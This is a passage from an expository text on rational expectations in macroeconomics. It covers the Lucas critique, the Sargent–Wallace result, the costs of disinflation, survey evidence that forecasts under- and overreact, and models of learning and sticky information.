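In the 1960s and 1970s, economists judged a proposed policy by feeding it into equations fitted to past behavior. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that such equations summarize people's decisions, which depend on the policies people expect. A new policy therefore changes the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

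One of his examples was Friedman's permanent income rule, in which the current year's income has a weight of 33 percent. Suppose the government starts paying every household $1,000 a year, permanently, and everyone knows it. The fitted rule implies that households' idea of their normal income rises by $330 in the first year and $551 by the second. Households that believe the announcement would add the full $1,000 at once. If the payment is instead a one-off, the rule again gives $330 in the first year, although households that know this should hardly change their idea of a normal income. (Lucas's own formula also discounts future income, which this version leaves out.)

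Lucas's investment example was a tax credit that makes new equipment cheaper. Standard estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Assuming a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would raise the capital stock firms want by about 7 times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically absent for five years, then available for one, the ratio was 4.5. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, since firms can't adjust all their equipment within a year.

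His third example was the Phillips curve. Sellers whose prices go up can't tell right away whether all prices are rising or only their own, and they produce more only to the extent that the rise seems specific to their own market. If economy-wide price surprises vary as much as local ones, sellers should attribute half of a surprise to their own market. If erratic policy makes the economy-wide surprises nine times as variable, they should attribute only a tenth to it, so output responds a fifth as much. Steadily higher inflation doesn't raise output at all once everyone expects it.

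Lucas largely exempted short-term forecasting from his critique. Forecasters were already adjusting their equations after each run of errors, and he expected their accuracy to improve further. An equation can therefore predict the next quarter well even if it is useless for choosing between policies.

How much this matters in practice depends on how closely people follow policy. Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, doubt that the critique ever influenced policymakers much. They cite the economist Alan Blinder, who thinks policy announcements affect expectations too little to matter much.

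### Can a predictable policy affect output?

In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace drew a more radical conclusion. In a simplified version of their argument, output differs from its normal level only when inflation surprises people:

output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation) + noise.

The central bank follows a rule, such as easing in recessions, and its control of inflation is imperfect:

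inflation = what the rule implies + a random miss.

People who know the rule, and have the same information as the central bank, expect exactly the inflation that the rule implies. Subtracting it leaves

output gap = b × random miss + noise.

The policy rule no longer appears in the equation, so a central bank that eases in every recession gets the same output as one that never does. A central bank can change output only by acting unpredictably.

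The Sargent–Wallace result requires that only surprises move output, that people know the policy rule and the data behind it, and that they can reset every wage and price before the policy takes effect. Stanley Fischer dropped the last assumption in 1977. In his model, workers sign two-year contracts. If a recession starts in the first year, the central bank can ease in the second, when everyone knows about the recession but many workers can't yet renegotiate. Policy then works even though expectations are rational, so the result depends as much on flexible wages and prices as on rational expectations. Sargent later accepted that policy can matter in models with rational expectations.

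### Bringing inflation down from 8 to 2 percent

The same equation gives the output lost to disinflation, a lasting reduction in inflation. Suppose everyone expects 8 percent inflation, and the central bank announces that it will keep inflation at 2 percent from now on and then does so. Let b = 0.5, so each percentage point by which inflation falls short of expectations lowers a year's output by half a percent.

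| Year | Inflation | Adaptive forecast, γ = 0.5 | Error | Output gap, % | Rational forecast, if believed | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | −6 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| All later years | 2 | falls towards 2 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | −12 | −6 | | 0 |

With adaptive forecasters, the economy loses 6 percent of a year's output to reduce inflation by 6 points. The sacrifice ratio, the percentage of a year's output lost per point of disinflation, is therefore 1. It is 0 if forecasters are rational and believe the announcement.

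Lowering inflation more slowly doesn't reduce the total loss under adaptive expectations. Each year's forecast changes by γ times the error, so the errors must sum to the total change in the forecast divided by γ. With a total change of −6 and γ = 0.5, the errors sum to −12, whatever path inflation takes. If γ is only 0.15, they sum to −40.

Rational forecasters don't have to believe the announcement. If they see a 50 percent chance that the central bank will give up and let inflation stay at 8 percent, they forecast 5 percent. When inflation comes in at 2 percent, their error is −3 points and output falls by 1.5 percent. The error would have been +3 points if the bank had given up, so the forecast was unbiased. A fall in output during disinflation can therefore mean that people forecast adaptively, or that they had good reason to doubt the central bank.

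### What actual disinflations have cost

In the early 1980s, a widely cited estimate was that lowering US inflation by one percentage point would reduce output by $220 billion, almost 9 percent of a year's output and about nine times the loss in the example. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, thought the estimate was wrong because it assumed that inflation had a momentum of its own. In his view, people expected high inflation because they expected the government to keep running large deficits and creating money, and they would quickly expect lower inflation if it credibly stopped.

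His evidence came from Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany in the early 1920s. Austrian retail prices more than doubled in August 1922 and almost doubled again in September. By December they had fallen 13 percent. The currency had already stopped losing value in late August, when the League of Nations began serious talks about rescuing Austria's finances, even though the government was still printing money to cover its deficits. Austria then agreed to balance its budget and set up a central bank that could lend to the government only against gold or foreign assets. Germany's inflation stopped just as suddenly in November 1923, after a decree capped the government's borrowing from a new note-issuing bank. The government also cut its staff by a quarter.

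The speed is hard to explain with adaptive expectations. At the slowest rate of adjustment Cagan estimated for hyperinflations, 5 percent a month, people would have needed more than a year to give up even half their old forecast.

The evidence on how stabilization affected unemployment and output is weaker. The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefits rose from 83,000 in December 1922 to 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by November. Sargent couldn't tell how much of this was due to the stabilization and how much to the breakup of the Austro-Hungarian empire. Polish unemployment more than doubled in the year after prices stabilized, from about 68,000 to 159,000. Hungary's unemployment figures begin only after its inflation had ended. German output per person rose by more than 40 percent in 1924, but the French occupation of the Ruhr had depressed it the year before.

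These disinflations seem to have cost very little compared with the $220 billion estimate, though probably not nothing. They may also have been easier than ending an inflation of 8 percent. By October 1923, the foreign currency circulating in Germany was worth at least as much as the central bank's notes, and presumably few people still had long wage contracts in marks. Sargent thought the extreme cases were useful because they made the forces at work easy to see.

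Ending more ordinary inflations has meant losing output. Schoenholtz and colleagues, in *Managing Disinflations*, examined the large disinflations since 1950 in the United States and several other major economies, and found none that a central bank had achieved without a recession or a substantial loss of output. A Federal Reserve paper, *How Large is the Output Cost of Disinflation?* (2022), simulated a disinflation in 40 models of the US economy and got sacrifice ratios that were high by historical standards. Federal Reserve policymakers were more optimistic in early 2023, when they expected to restore price stability without a fall in GDP and with unemployment not much above 4.5 percent. Money and Banking's *Managing Disinflation* reported this forecast with some doubt.

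The optimists were right. *Tradeoffs over Rate Cycles* (Forbes, Ha and Kose, 2025) compares periods of rising interest rates in 24 advanced economies since 1970. After the pandemic, the median sacrifice ratio was close to zero, the lowest of any period examined, while inflation fell by a median of 8.5 points, according to the NBER's *Post-Pandemic Disinflation in the Historical Context* (2025). For the United States, *Fighting Inflation after the Pandemic* (Forbes, 2025) gives a ratio of 0.01, compared with an earlier average of 0.7 to 0.8.

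She attributes part of this to credibility. Long-term inflation expectations stayed fairly close to 2 percent even when inflation in advanced economies averaged over 7 percent, so central banks had less need to bring them down. This is consistent with forecasters being rational and believing the central bank, but the ratio was also low for other reasons. Central banks started late, which let inflation climb higher and made the later fall larger. Government spending cushioned output, and the kinds of shocks behind the inflation made it easier to reverse. The ratio also leaves out how much prices rose in the meantime. Over four years, US prices rose 8 percentage points more than they would have at 2 percent inflation.

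A slow adaptive rule could also explain much of why inflation fell with little lost output. If people expect 2 percent inflation and adjust with γ = 0.15, one year of 7 percent inflation raises their expectation to 2.75 percent. Inflation can then fall from 7 to 2.75 percent without dropping below what people expect, and only the last 0.75 points, down to 2 percent, require output to fall below normal. The episode is therefore good evidence that expectations hadn't risen very far, but much weaker evidence about how people form them.

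### Do people know the model?

The farmers in the example needed to know the price equation to forecast a price of 50, and real farmers don't know it. Even a farmer who did would also need to know what other farmers expect. If everyone else expects last year's price of 58, the next price will be 43.6, and a farmer who solves the equation and forecasts 50 will be wrong.

Lucas replied that his approach doesn't assume people have "unnatural powers of instantly divining" what a policy is. He claimed only that economists can't predict how people will respond to a policy unless economists and the public understand it in the same way. In 1986, he described economics as the study of decision rules that people have found to work in a range of situations and no longer revise much. On this view, people learn rational forecasts by trial and error, as the adaptive farmers nearly did within three years.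 But this defense doesn't cover new policies. Eusepi and Preston recount that Sargent conceded economists had "virtually no theory of the transition itself".

Muth's profit argument has a problem here too. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, pointed out that whether competition drives out producers with poor forecasts depends on how costly and difficult it is to make rational ones. If a better forecast costs more than it earns, a sensible firm won't buy it. Benjamin Friedman (1979) similarly distinguished the assumption that people use information efficiently, which few economists would dispute, from the assumption that they have enough of it to work out how the whole economy will respond.

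### More than one rational forecast

In some models, several different forecasts would each prove correct if everyone held them. Suppose the gap between inflation and its target this year is β times the gap people expect next year. If β = 0.5, a gap of 1 point today is consistent with rational expectations only if people expect 2 points next year, 4 the year after, and so on without limit. Economists usually rule out such explosive paths, which leaves a gap of zero as the only solution. If β = 2, a gap of 1 point today requires people to expect only 0.5 next year and 0.25 the year after. A gap of 4 points, or of −3, would also halve each year. People's forecasts are exactly right on all of these paths, so rationality alone doesn't determine which one the economy takes.

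One reply is that central banks can choose policies that leave only one stable outcome. Eusepi and Preston think this makes the problem less serious in modern models of monetary policy. Another reply is that people who learn from experience will settle on one outcome. This happens in some models, but in others learning can lead people to an outcome driven by an irrelevant signal that everyone treats as meaningful.

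### Changes that nobody could foresee

Rational forecasters need probabilities for what might happen, and it isn't obvious where they would get them when an event has no precedent. Lucas, for example, thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what rule firms believed lay behind the US investment tax credit of 1962, because the policy was so new.

Economists responded with models in which the economy switches between regimes, such as high and low inflation, with fixed probabilities that people know. Roman Frydman and Edmund Phelps objected in 2013 that these models recreate the same problem for regimes, since people must know every possible regime and its probability in advance. The objection seems right for unprecedented events, but less so when a central bank that has fought inflation several times does so again.

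A failed test of rational expectations can be hard to interpret. After a change nobody could have foreseen, even careful forecasters may make several errors in the same direction while they work out what has happened, and those errors are predictable only in hindsight.

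## What surveys show about people's forecast errors

If forecasts are rational, nothing that people knew when they made them can predict the errors. Surveys record what people forecast and official statistics record what happened, so economists can check this with a regression, which fits a straight line to past data:

error = a + b × (something people knew) + remainder.

Under rational expectations, a and b are both zero. Choosing what to put in the brackets is the hard part. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, warned that anyone who tries enough variables will eventually find one that seems to predict forecast errors. Most research has therefore concentrated on a few variables that every forecaster has: the forecast itself, the latest change in it and the latest outcome.

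### Two older tests

Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that relates outcomes to forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + remainder.

Rational forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1, so when people forecast 5 percent, the outcome averages 5 percent. Suppose instead that a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. When people forecast 5 percent, the outcome then averages 4, and when they forecast 1 percent, it averages 2. These forecasts are too extreme, and moving each one halfway towards 3 would improve them. If b is above 1, the forecasts are too timid. (Subtracting the forecast from both sides turns this into a regression of the error on the forecast, with slope b − 1.)

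William Nordhaus's test of 1987 doesn't use outcomes at all. It compares successive revisions of a forecast for the same period:

latest revision = b × previous revision + remainder.

An economist who raises her growth forecast in spring and already expects to raise it again in summer should raise it further now. Rational expectations therefore imply b = 0. A positive b means that people underreact, approaching their final view in small steps, while a negative b means that they tend to reverse part of each revision.

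Later corrections to official data can't affect the test because it doesn't use outcomes. Forecast revisions also contain less noise than outcomes, which makes patterns easier to find. Eva and Winkler tried to predict the forecast revisions of US professionals from their previous revisions, using only data available at the time. Compared with predicting no revision, this cut the mean squared error by 22 percent for the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers, but raised it by 13 percent for the unemployment rate.

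### The consensus moves too little

Coibion and Gorodnichenko combined errors and revisions in one regression:

consensus error = a + b × latest consensus revision + remainder.

The error and the revision concern the same future period. A positive b means that after the consensus forecast rises, the outcome tends to be higher still, so the forecast should have risen further (underreaction). A negative b means that the forecast rose too far (overreaction).

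In spring 2026, for example, the inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) rose by 0.9 points, to 3.5 percent. If b = 0, the new forecast needs no correction. If b = 0.5, a better forecast would have been about 3.95 percent.

In the version of their study published in 2015, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that b was 1.2 for SPF inflation forecasts three quarters ahead, according to *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020). When the consensus forecast rose by 1 point, inflation came in another 1.2 points higher on average, so forecasters should have revised by more than twice as much. Across 13 variables, the average coefficient was close to 0.7, and 8 of the 13 were significantly positive. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar results for academics, banks and non-financial businesses, and for professional forecasters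 in 12 industrialized countries. If people are rational but take in news only occasionally, the 1.2 estimate for inflation implies that they update every six to seven months.

A positive coefficient contradicts the idea that everyone is rational and has the same full information. It doesn't show that any single forecaster is irrational, because forecasters can't see how much the other panelists are revising when they answer the survey.

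The size of the coefficient also depends on the period. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, estimated it at 1.53 for inflation from 1968 to 2017, with a standard error of 0.42. From 1984 on it was only 0.29, with a standard error of 0.19. That is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. Much of the evidence that inflation forecasts adjust slowly therefore comes from the 1970s and early 1980s. The unemployment coefficient was much steadier, at 0.74 for the whole period and 0.81 from 1984.

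Coibion and Gorodnichenko dated the change differently. They estimated that underreaction weakened during the volatile 1970s, was lowest around 1983–84 and then grew as the economy became calmer, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the inflation coefficient. They also found that underreaction weakened a few quarters into a recession and forecasters adjusted with little delay after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These patterns make sense if people follow the news more closely when a lot is happening.

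### Individual forecasters often move too much

To find out whether individuals are rational, researchers have to compare each forecaster's errors with that forecaster's own revisions, which the forecaster knew. Bordalo and colleagues did this for 22 series of forecasts from the SPF and the Blue Chip survey, the longest of which covers 1968 to 2016. About 40 forecasters answered each survey. The table shows some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

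| Forecast, three quarters ahead | Consensus | Individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real GDP | 0.44 (0.23) | −0.15 (0.09) |
| GDP price index | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 (0.22) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| Industrial production | 0.71 (0.30) | −0.16 (0.09) |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) |
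| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 (0.27) | −0.19 (0.10) |

The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series. The individual coefficient was negative in 14, and significant at the 5 percent level in 8 of those. When individual forecasters raised their forecasts of industrial production, for example, they tended to raise them too far, while the average of the same forecasts tended to rise too little. Unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, with underreaction in both individual and consensus forecasts.

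An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Inflation has been 2 percent and is about to change by an amount that nobody can observe directly. Each forecaster privately estimates the change, and the estimate equals the true change plus an individual error. The errors have three times the variance of the true changes, so the best forecast moves by a quarter of the estimated change. These forecasters overreact and move their forecasts by three eighths of it.

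Now suppose inflation rises by 4 points, to 6 percent. The forecasters' mistakes cancel out, so their average estimate of the rise is 4 points and the consensus forecast rises by 1.5 points, to 3.5 percent. That forecast is 2.5 points too low. The consensus coefficient is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, which looks like strong underreaction.

A forecaster who estimates a change of 8 points raises her forecast by 3. Large estimates usually contain large mistakes, so over many years the true change averages only 2 points when she estimates 8. Her forecast is therefore 1 point too high on average after a revision of 3, and the individual coefficient is −1/3.

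If the forecasters were rational and moved their forecasts by only a quarter of their estimates, the individual coefficient would be zero and the consensus coefficient would be 3. The consensus underreacts in both cases because each person sensibly discounts a noisy private estimate, even though the average of the estimates has little noise. Individual overreaction makes the consensus underreact less.

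### How solid is the overreaction?

Typing errors can look like overreaction. If someone enters 30 instead of 3.0, the revision is far too high and the error is large and negative. Angeletos and colleagues found 57 extreme errors among 7,438 inflation forecasts in the SPF, and many appeared to come from an extra digit. Bordalo and colleagues had already removed the most extreme forecasts from their data. They also compared errors for one quarter with revisions for a different quarter, so that a single wrong number couldn't affect both, and still found that individuals overreacted.

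Even so, the result for output growth depends heavily on extreme observations. In the online appendix to *Asymmetric Attention* (2021), Alexandre Kohlhas and Ansgar Walther report an individual coefficient of −0.19 using all forecasts. When they drop the top and bottom 1 percent of errors and revisions, the coefficient shrinks to −0.02, with a standard error of 0.08. The dropped observations may be mistakes in the data or cases where people really did overreact.

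Results for inflation also conflict. The individual coefficient in Angeletos and colleagues' estimates is 0.14 for 1968–2017, which is indistinguishable from zero, but −0.26 from 1984 on. In *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, Kučinskas and Peters used a different method, tracking errors over time after a surprise, and found underreaction in both individual and consensus inflation forecasts. The evidence for overreaction is stronger for long-term interest rates and government spending than for inflation, and it clearly doesn't support overreaction for unemployment.

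### Too much weight on the latest outcome

Kohlhas and Walther (2021), in *Asymmetric Attention*, added a regression on the latest outcome instead of the latest revision:

error = a + b × latest outcome + remainder.

A negative b means people forecast too high when the variable is already high, as if they expected good or bad times to last longer than they do. A positive b would mean they gave too little weight to the current state of the economy. The paper's 2018 draft gives the start of the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the first pattern, because growth had been high and forecasts of it were far too optimistic.

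The next table shows both kinds of coefficient for average forecasts in four surveys. The data start between 1970 and 1999 and end in early 2020. The Livingston Survey covers economists at non-financial firms, banks, universities and government agencies.

| Survey and forecast | On latest outcome | On consensus revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US SPF, output growth | −0.10 (0.05) | 0.78 (0.26) |
| US SPF, consumer prices | −0.19 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.23) |
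| US SPF, GDP price index | 0.08 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.29) |
| Euro area SPF, output growth | −0.12 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.22) |
| Euro area SPF, inflation | −0.01 (0.13) | 0.50 (0.43) |
| Livingston, output growth | −0.12 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.20) |
| Livingston, inflation | −0.16 (0.10) | 1.18 (0.72) |
| Michigan households, inflation | −0.10 (0.10) | 0.66 (0.33) |

Seven of the eight coefficients on the latest outcome are negative, and all eight on revisions are positive. The same consensus forecasts seem to overreact to recent conditions and underreact to news. But the coefficients on the latest outcome are small. If growth is 3 points above normal, a coefficient of −0.10 implies that the next forecast will be about 0.3 points too high, compared with typical errors of well over a point. Several could also be due to chance. Angeletos and colleagues found no significant coefficient of this kind for unemployment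 or inflation, in the full period or from 1984 on.

### Too little at first, too much later

Angeletos and colleagues explained how the two patterns can both occur. They tracked average forecasts and outcomes in the quarters after two kinds of shock, one that accounts for most of the business-cycle variation in unemployment and one that does the same for inflation. Forecasts moved too little at first but later overshot, predicting larger and longer-lasting effects than occurred.

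In a made-up example, a shock raises unemployment by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points in four successive periods, while forecasters had predicted rises of 1, 1.3, 1.2 and 0.9 points. Their errors are +1, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Regressing these errors on forecast revisions gives more weight to the early ones and indicates underreaction, while regressing them on the latest outcome gives more weight to the later ones and indicates overreaction.

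Adaptive expectations could also produce this reversal, since an adaptive forecaster lags behind a shock when it arrives and then overestimates its remaining effect as it fades. Angeletos and colleagues rejected the adaptive rule because it implies that individual forecasts adjust as slowly as the consensus, and because it doesn't explain why one forecaster's errors can be predicted from others' earlier revisions. They favored an explanation that combines private information spread across forecasters with a tendency to expect conditions to last longer than they do.

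### Could anyone have used these patterns?

All these coefficients come from in-sample fits. Eva and Winkler tested out of sample whether the same patterns could have improved forecasts at the time.

For each quarter, researchers used a regression to predict the survey forecast's error and added that predicted error to the forecast. They then compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. To judge how large a gain in accuracy could arise by luck, they repeated the exercise on 10,000 artificial histories constructed so that errors were unpredictable.

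The table shows the percentage by which each correction would have reduced the MSE of consensus forecasts three quarters ahead. Negative numbers mean the correction would have made forecasts worse. The second column uses coefficients estimated with hindsight, and the others use only data available at the time.

| Forecast | Revisions, with hindsight | Revisions, real time | Average past error | Previous error | Mincer–Zarnowitz |
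| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 0.3 | −25.1 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| Real GDP | −0.5 | −11.9 | −4.0 | 0.5 | −15.3 |
| GDP price index | 3.4 | −2.3 | −41.6 | 12.2 | −47.6 |
| Consumer prices | 2.7 | 1.5 | −7.3 | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Housing starts | 13.2 | 4.7 | −4.3 | 11.7 | −10.0 |
| Federal funds rate | 21.9 | 20.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 | −0.7 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 19.0 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
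| Ten-year Treasury rate | 2.5 | −0.1 | 29.5 | −4.6 | 5.4 |

(Hindsight can produce a negative number because the coefficients come from the full period, while the score leaves out the first 40 quarters.)

Correcting for revisions would have raised the root mean squared error (RMSE) of unemployment forecasts by about 12 percent and lowered that of federal funds rate forecasts by about 11 percent. Unemployment forecasts would have worsened even though the unemployment coefficient in Bordalo and colleagues' data is four times its standard error. However, their sample ends in 2016, while Eva and Winkler's includes the pandemic.

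According to the paper, the GDP correction helped after the 2008 crisis but failed after Covid-19 struck in 2020. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts, and the correction cut them further on the assumption that forecasters had underreacted. The economy then rebounded faster than even the original forecasts implied. The unemployment correction probably failed for the same reason.

No correction in the table helps consistently across output, unemployment and inflation. Eva and Winkler ran so many tests that they attribute isolated successes, such as using the previous error to correct forecasts of the GDP price index, to luck. Corrections do help with interest rates, which fell for decades while forecasters kept predicting rates that were too high. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the consensus forecast of the ten-year Treasury rate was about half a point too high on average. Subtracting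 the average past error would have cut the MSE by 29.5 percent for that rate and by 40 percent for the yields on Baa-rated corporate bonds, which are riskier. Eva and Winkler think this persistent bias also explains why most of the other corrections work for short-term rates.

Their most reliable finding is that a forecaster who was above the consensus in an earlier survey tends to be too high again, so moving that person's forecast towards the consensus improves it. This worked in real time for all 23 variables they tested. The mean squared error fell by 1.3 percent for unemployment, 3.4 percent for consumer prices, 6 percent for real GDP and up to 20.6 percent for state and local government spending, and the gains built up steadily over the years. Panelists could have made this correction themselves, since earlier consensus forecasts are public.

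The correction by Bordalo and colleagues, based on an individual's own forecast revisions, was less dependable. It reduced the mean squared error by 2.2 percent for real GDP and 8 percent for the federal funds rate, but raised it by 11.4 percent for unemployment.

### What the failures mean

Eva and Winkler don't claim their results settle whether expectations are rational. A correction can fail in real time because the bias never existed, because 40 quarters are too few to measure it, or because it keeps changing. If too little data were the only problem, corrections should work much better on individual forecasts, which provide many more observations, but they did so only for some variables. Allowing for a changing bias by estimating the coefficients on just the latest 40 quarters didn't help, because the estimates became noisier.

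A bias that changes with circumstances would still matter for the study of how people think. Forecasters may underreact in some periods and overreact in others, as they seem to have done around the pandemic. A regression with a single coefficient would average over these periods and hide the change.

The successful corrections don't prove that forecasters are irrational either. Farmer and colleagues argued in 2021 that rational people can make errors in the same direction for a very long time if they start with a firm view about long-run conditions. A forecaster in 1990 had good reason to think that interest rates would eventually return to their earlier levels. Learning otherwise could take decades, even for someone who weighed the evidence correctly. A correction based on past errors would have improved this forecaster's predictions while rates kept falling, but worsened them once rates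 unexpectedly rose.

Another defense is Zarnowitz's point that a biased forecast may be best for people who lose more from errors in one direction. Bordalo and colleagues replied that such bias should produce a nonzero average error, but the average consensus error was close to zero for most variables other than interest rates, and was 0.00 points for unemployment.

Concern for reputation could also affect forecasts. Forecasters who fear standing out may stay close to the others, but that would produce underreaction, so it can't explain the overreaction in individual forecasts. Forecasters who want attention may exaggerate, which could explain it, but Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction in the SPF, whose panelists are anonymous, as well as in Blue Chip, which publishes names.

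In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) drew a different conclusion from the instability. They derived what five behavioral models and three rational ones imply for regressions of individuals' inflation forecast errors on their forecast revisions. The estimated coefficients changed over time in ways that contradicted all eight models. This fits Frydman's earlier argument with Phelps about changes that nobody can foresee. It also means that a nonzero coefficient from one period is weak evidence of a lasting habit. But the failure of these eight models doesn't establish that the changes were unforeseeable, since another model might fit.

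### Households and firms

Households' inflation forecasts are much worse than professionals', mainly because households disagree so much. Eva and Winkler corrected each household's forecast based on how far it was from the previous month's average. This cut the mean squared error (MSE) by 89 percent in the Michigan survey and by 80 percent in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE). The best correction came close to replacing each answer with that average. Even replacing every answer with a single number, estimated from past data, would have cut the MSE by more than 60 percent in both surveys.

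The average household forecast is also biased, but the bias isn't constant. From about 1990, Michigan respondents' average expectation stayed above actual inflation for two decades. Removing the average bias would have cut the mean squared error of the average forecast by 24 percent with hindsight, but by only 3 percent in real time. The median was much closer to actual inflation, because a minority of very high answers pulls up the average.

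It is harder to test whether households underreact to news. The Michigan survey always asks about the next twelve months, so successive answers refer to different periods and are not true revisions. Kohlhas and Walther therefore used only the part of the change in expectations that moves with oil prices, which gives the coefficient of 0.66 in their table. Eva and Winkler used the monthly change itself and found that it did not improve Michigan forecasts.

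There is less evidence about firms. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction among professional forecasters at non-financial businesses, and the Livingston results have the same signs as the SPF's. But these forecasts come from economists who work for firms, and the managers who set prices and wages may know less about the economy as a whole and more about their own market.

### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

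The largest recent errors came when inflation surged after the pandemic. In Montes-Galdón's comparison, the median inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was too low by an average of 3.9 percentage points until mid-2022, and after that only slightly too high.

While inflation was rising, forecasters kept raising their forecasts, but inflation still exceeded them. This is the pattern of underreaction, so correcting for revisions would have made the forecasts more accurate. Most of the 1.5 percent gain for consumer prices in the table comes from this episode. From 2007 to 2020, the same correction would have made consumer price forecasts worse, so a forecaster in early 2021 would have had little reason to trust it.

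The run of positive errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasts cover overlapping periods and the same few months of high inflation contribute to the errors in several of them.

Household medians were too low as well. In the SCE, correcting the median for its monthly changes would have cut the MSE by 5 percent, with all of the gain coming in 2022. The average SCE forecast, however, was very close to actual inflation that year. It had been too high for years before inflation rose to that level, so its accuracy in 2022 does not necessarily mean that households foresaw the surge.

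Ma (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, attributes up to 70 percent of the observed bias in forecasts to past and present attention to news. The part due to current attention rises sharply in recessions and after very bad news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found earlier that consensus forecasts adjust faster in recessions. Both results could hold if closer attention makes people react sooner but also give the latest news too much weight.

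## Learning, slow information and overreaction as explanations of the errors

A consensus forecast can move too slowly because forecasters are still learning how the economy behaves, haven't seen the latest news, or have seen it but don't trust it. These reasons don't explain why individual forecasts often move too far, so economists use separate models to explain that.

### Learning a rule from the data

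In models of adaptive learning, people forecast with a rule that has unknown numbers in it, and they re-estimate those numbers as data arrive. In the simplest case, they believe that inflation varies randomly around a fixed average that they don't know. If aₜ is their estimate of the average after seeing inflation yₜ, they update it by

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + g(yₜ − aₜ₋₁),

where g is the gain, the weight on the latest surprise. Their forecast is simply their estimate, so with a constant gain this is the adaptive rule with γ = g. If the gain is instead 1/t in year t, the estimate is the plain average of all the data so far, and each new year matters less than the one before. A constant gain lets old data fade, which suits people who suspect that the economy changes.

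Learning differs from adaptive expectations once the rule includes other variables. Eusepi and Preston describe people who forecast inflation from the output gap. If x is the variable they forecast from and b is the number they multiply it by, they update b after each outcome:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + g × xₜ₋₁ × (yₜ − bₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁) / Rₜ,

where Rₜ is a running average of x². Suppose b = 0.5 and x = 4, so they forecast 2, and the outcome is 3. With g = 0.1 and R = 16, b rises by 0.1 × 4 × 1/16 = 0.025, to 0.525. They have corrected the rule, and the next forecast still depends on the next x. If x drops to zero, so does their forecast, whereas an adaptive forecaster would take years to get there.

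When average inflation shifts, learners make errors in the same direction until their estimates catch up. Studies of this kind typically use gains between 0.01 and 0.05, according to Liao. With quarterly data and a gain of 0.02, people need 34 quarters, or more than eight years, to close half the gap between their estimate and the new average. Learning may well explain why forecasters' interest rate predictions stayed too high for decades, but it is unlikely to explain why the consensus misses half of the news in a single quarter.

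Learning can be even slower when beliefs affect the outcome. In Eusepi and Preston's example, inflation depends partly on the inflation that firms expect. If each point of expected inflation adds 0.9 points to actual inflation, firms that expect an average of 10 percent will see an average of 9 percent. The rational forecast is zero, but firms see an error of only 1 point, so they revise their belief slowly. It eventually falls towards zero. If each point of expected inflation added more than one point to actual inflation, their belief would keep moving away from zero.

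Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, let the gain depend on age. They proposed that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. A surprise therefore changes young people's forecasts more, because it makes up a larger share of their experience. For example, if the gain is 3 divided by the number of quarters someone has lived, a quarter in which inflation is 8 points above expectations raises a 30-year-old's forecast by 0.2 points and a 60-year-old's by 0.1.

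Malmendier and Nagel found support for this in 57 years of individual answers to the Michigan survey. The theory explains why young and old people disagreed so much in the 1970s, which is hard to explain if people disagree only because each gets random private information. *Aggregate Implications of Heterogeneous Inflation Expectations*, which uses a different data set, also found that people's own inflation history matters. But once it controlled for that history, age groups did not differ significantly in how they adjusted their expectations to current information.

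### Old news and noisy news

In 2002, Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed a model of sticky information. Each period, a share λ of people learn nothing new and keep their old forecast. Everyone else gets all the available information and forecasts rationally. If R is the rational forecast, F the consensus and F₋₁ the previous consensus for the same date, then

F = (1 − λ)R + λF₋₁,

which rearranges to

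R − F = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (F − F₋₁).

The outcome differs from R only by an error that nobody could have predicted. A regression of consensus errors on consensus revisions should therefore have the slope β = λ/(1 − λ), so

λ = β/(1 + β).

In their 2010 paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β = 1.23 for inflation, which gives λ = 0.55. Suppose news arrives that should raise everyone's forecast by 4 points. In the first quarter, 45 percent of forecasters update and the consensus rises by 1.8 points, leaving it 2.2 points too low. In each later quarter, 45 percent of those who haven't yet updated do so. The remaining error is always about 1.2 times the latest revision.

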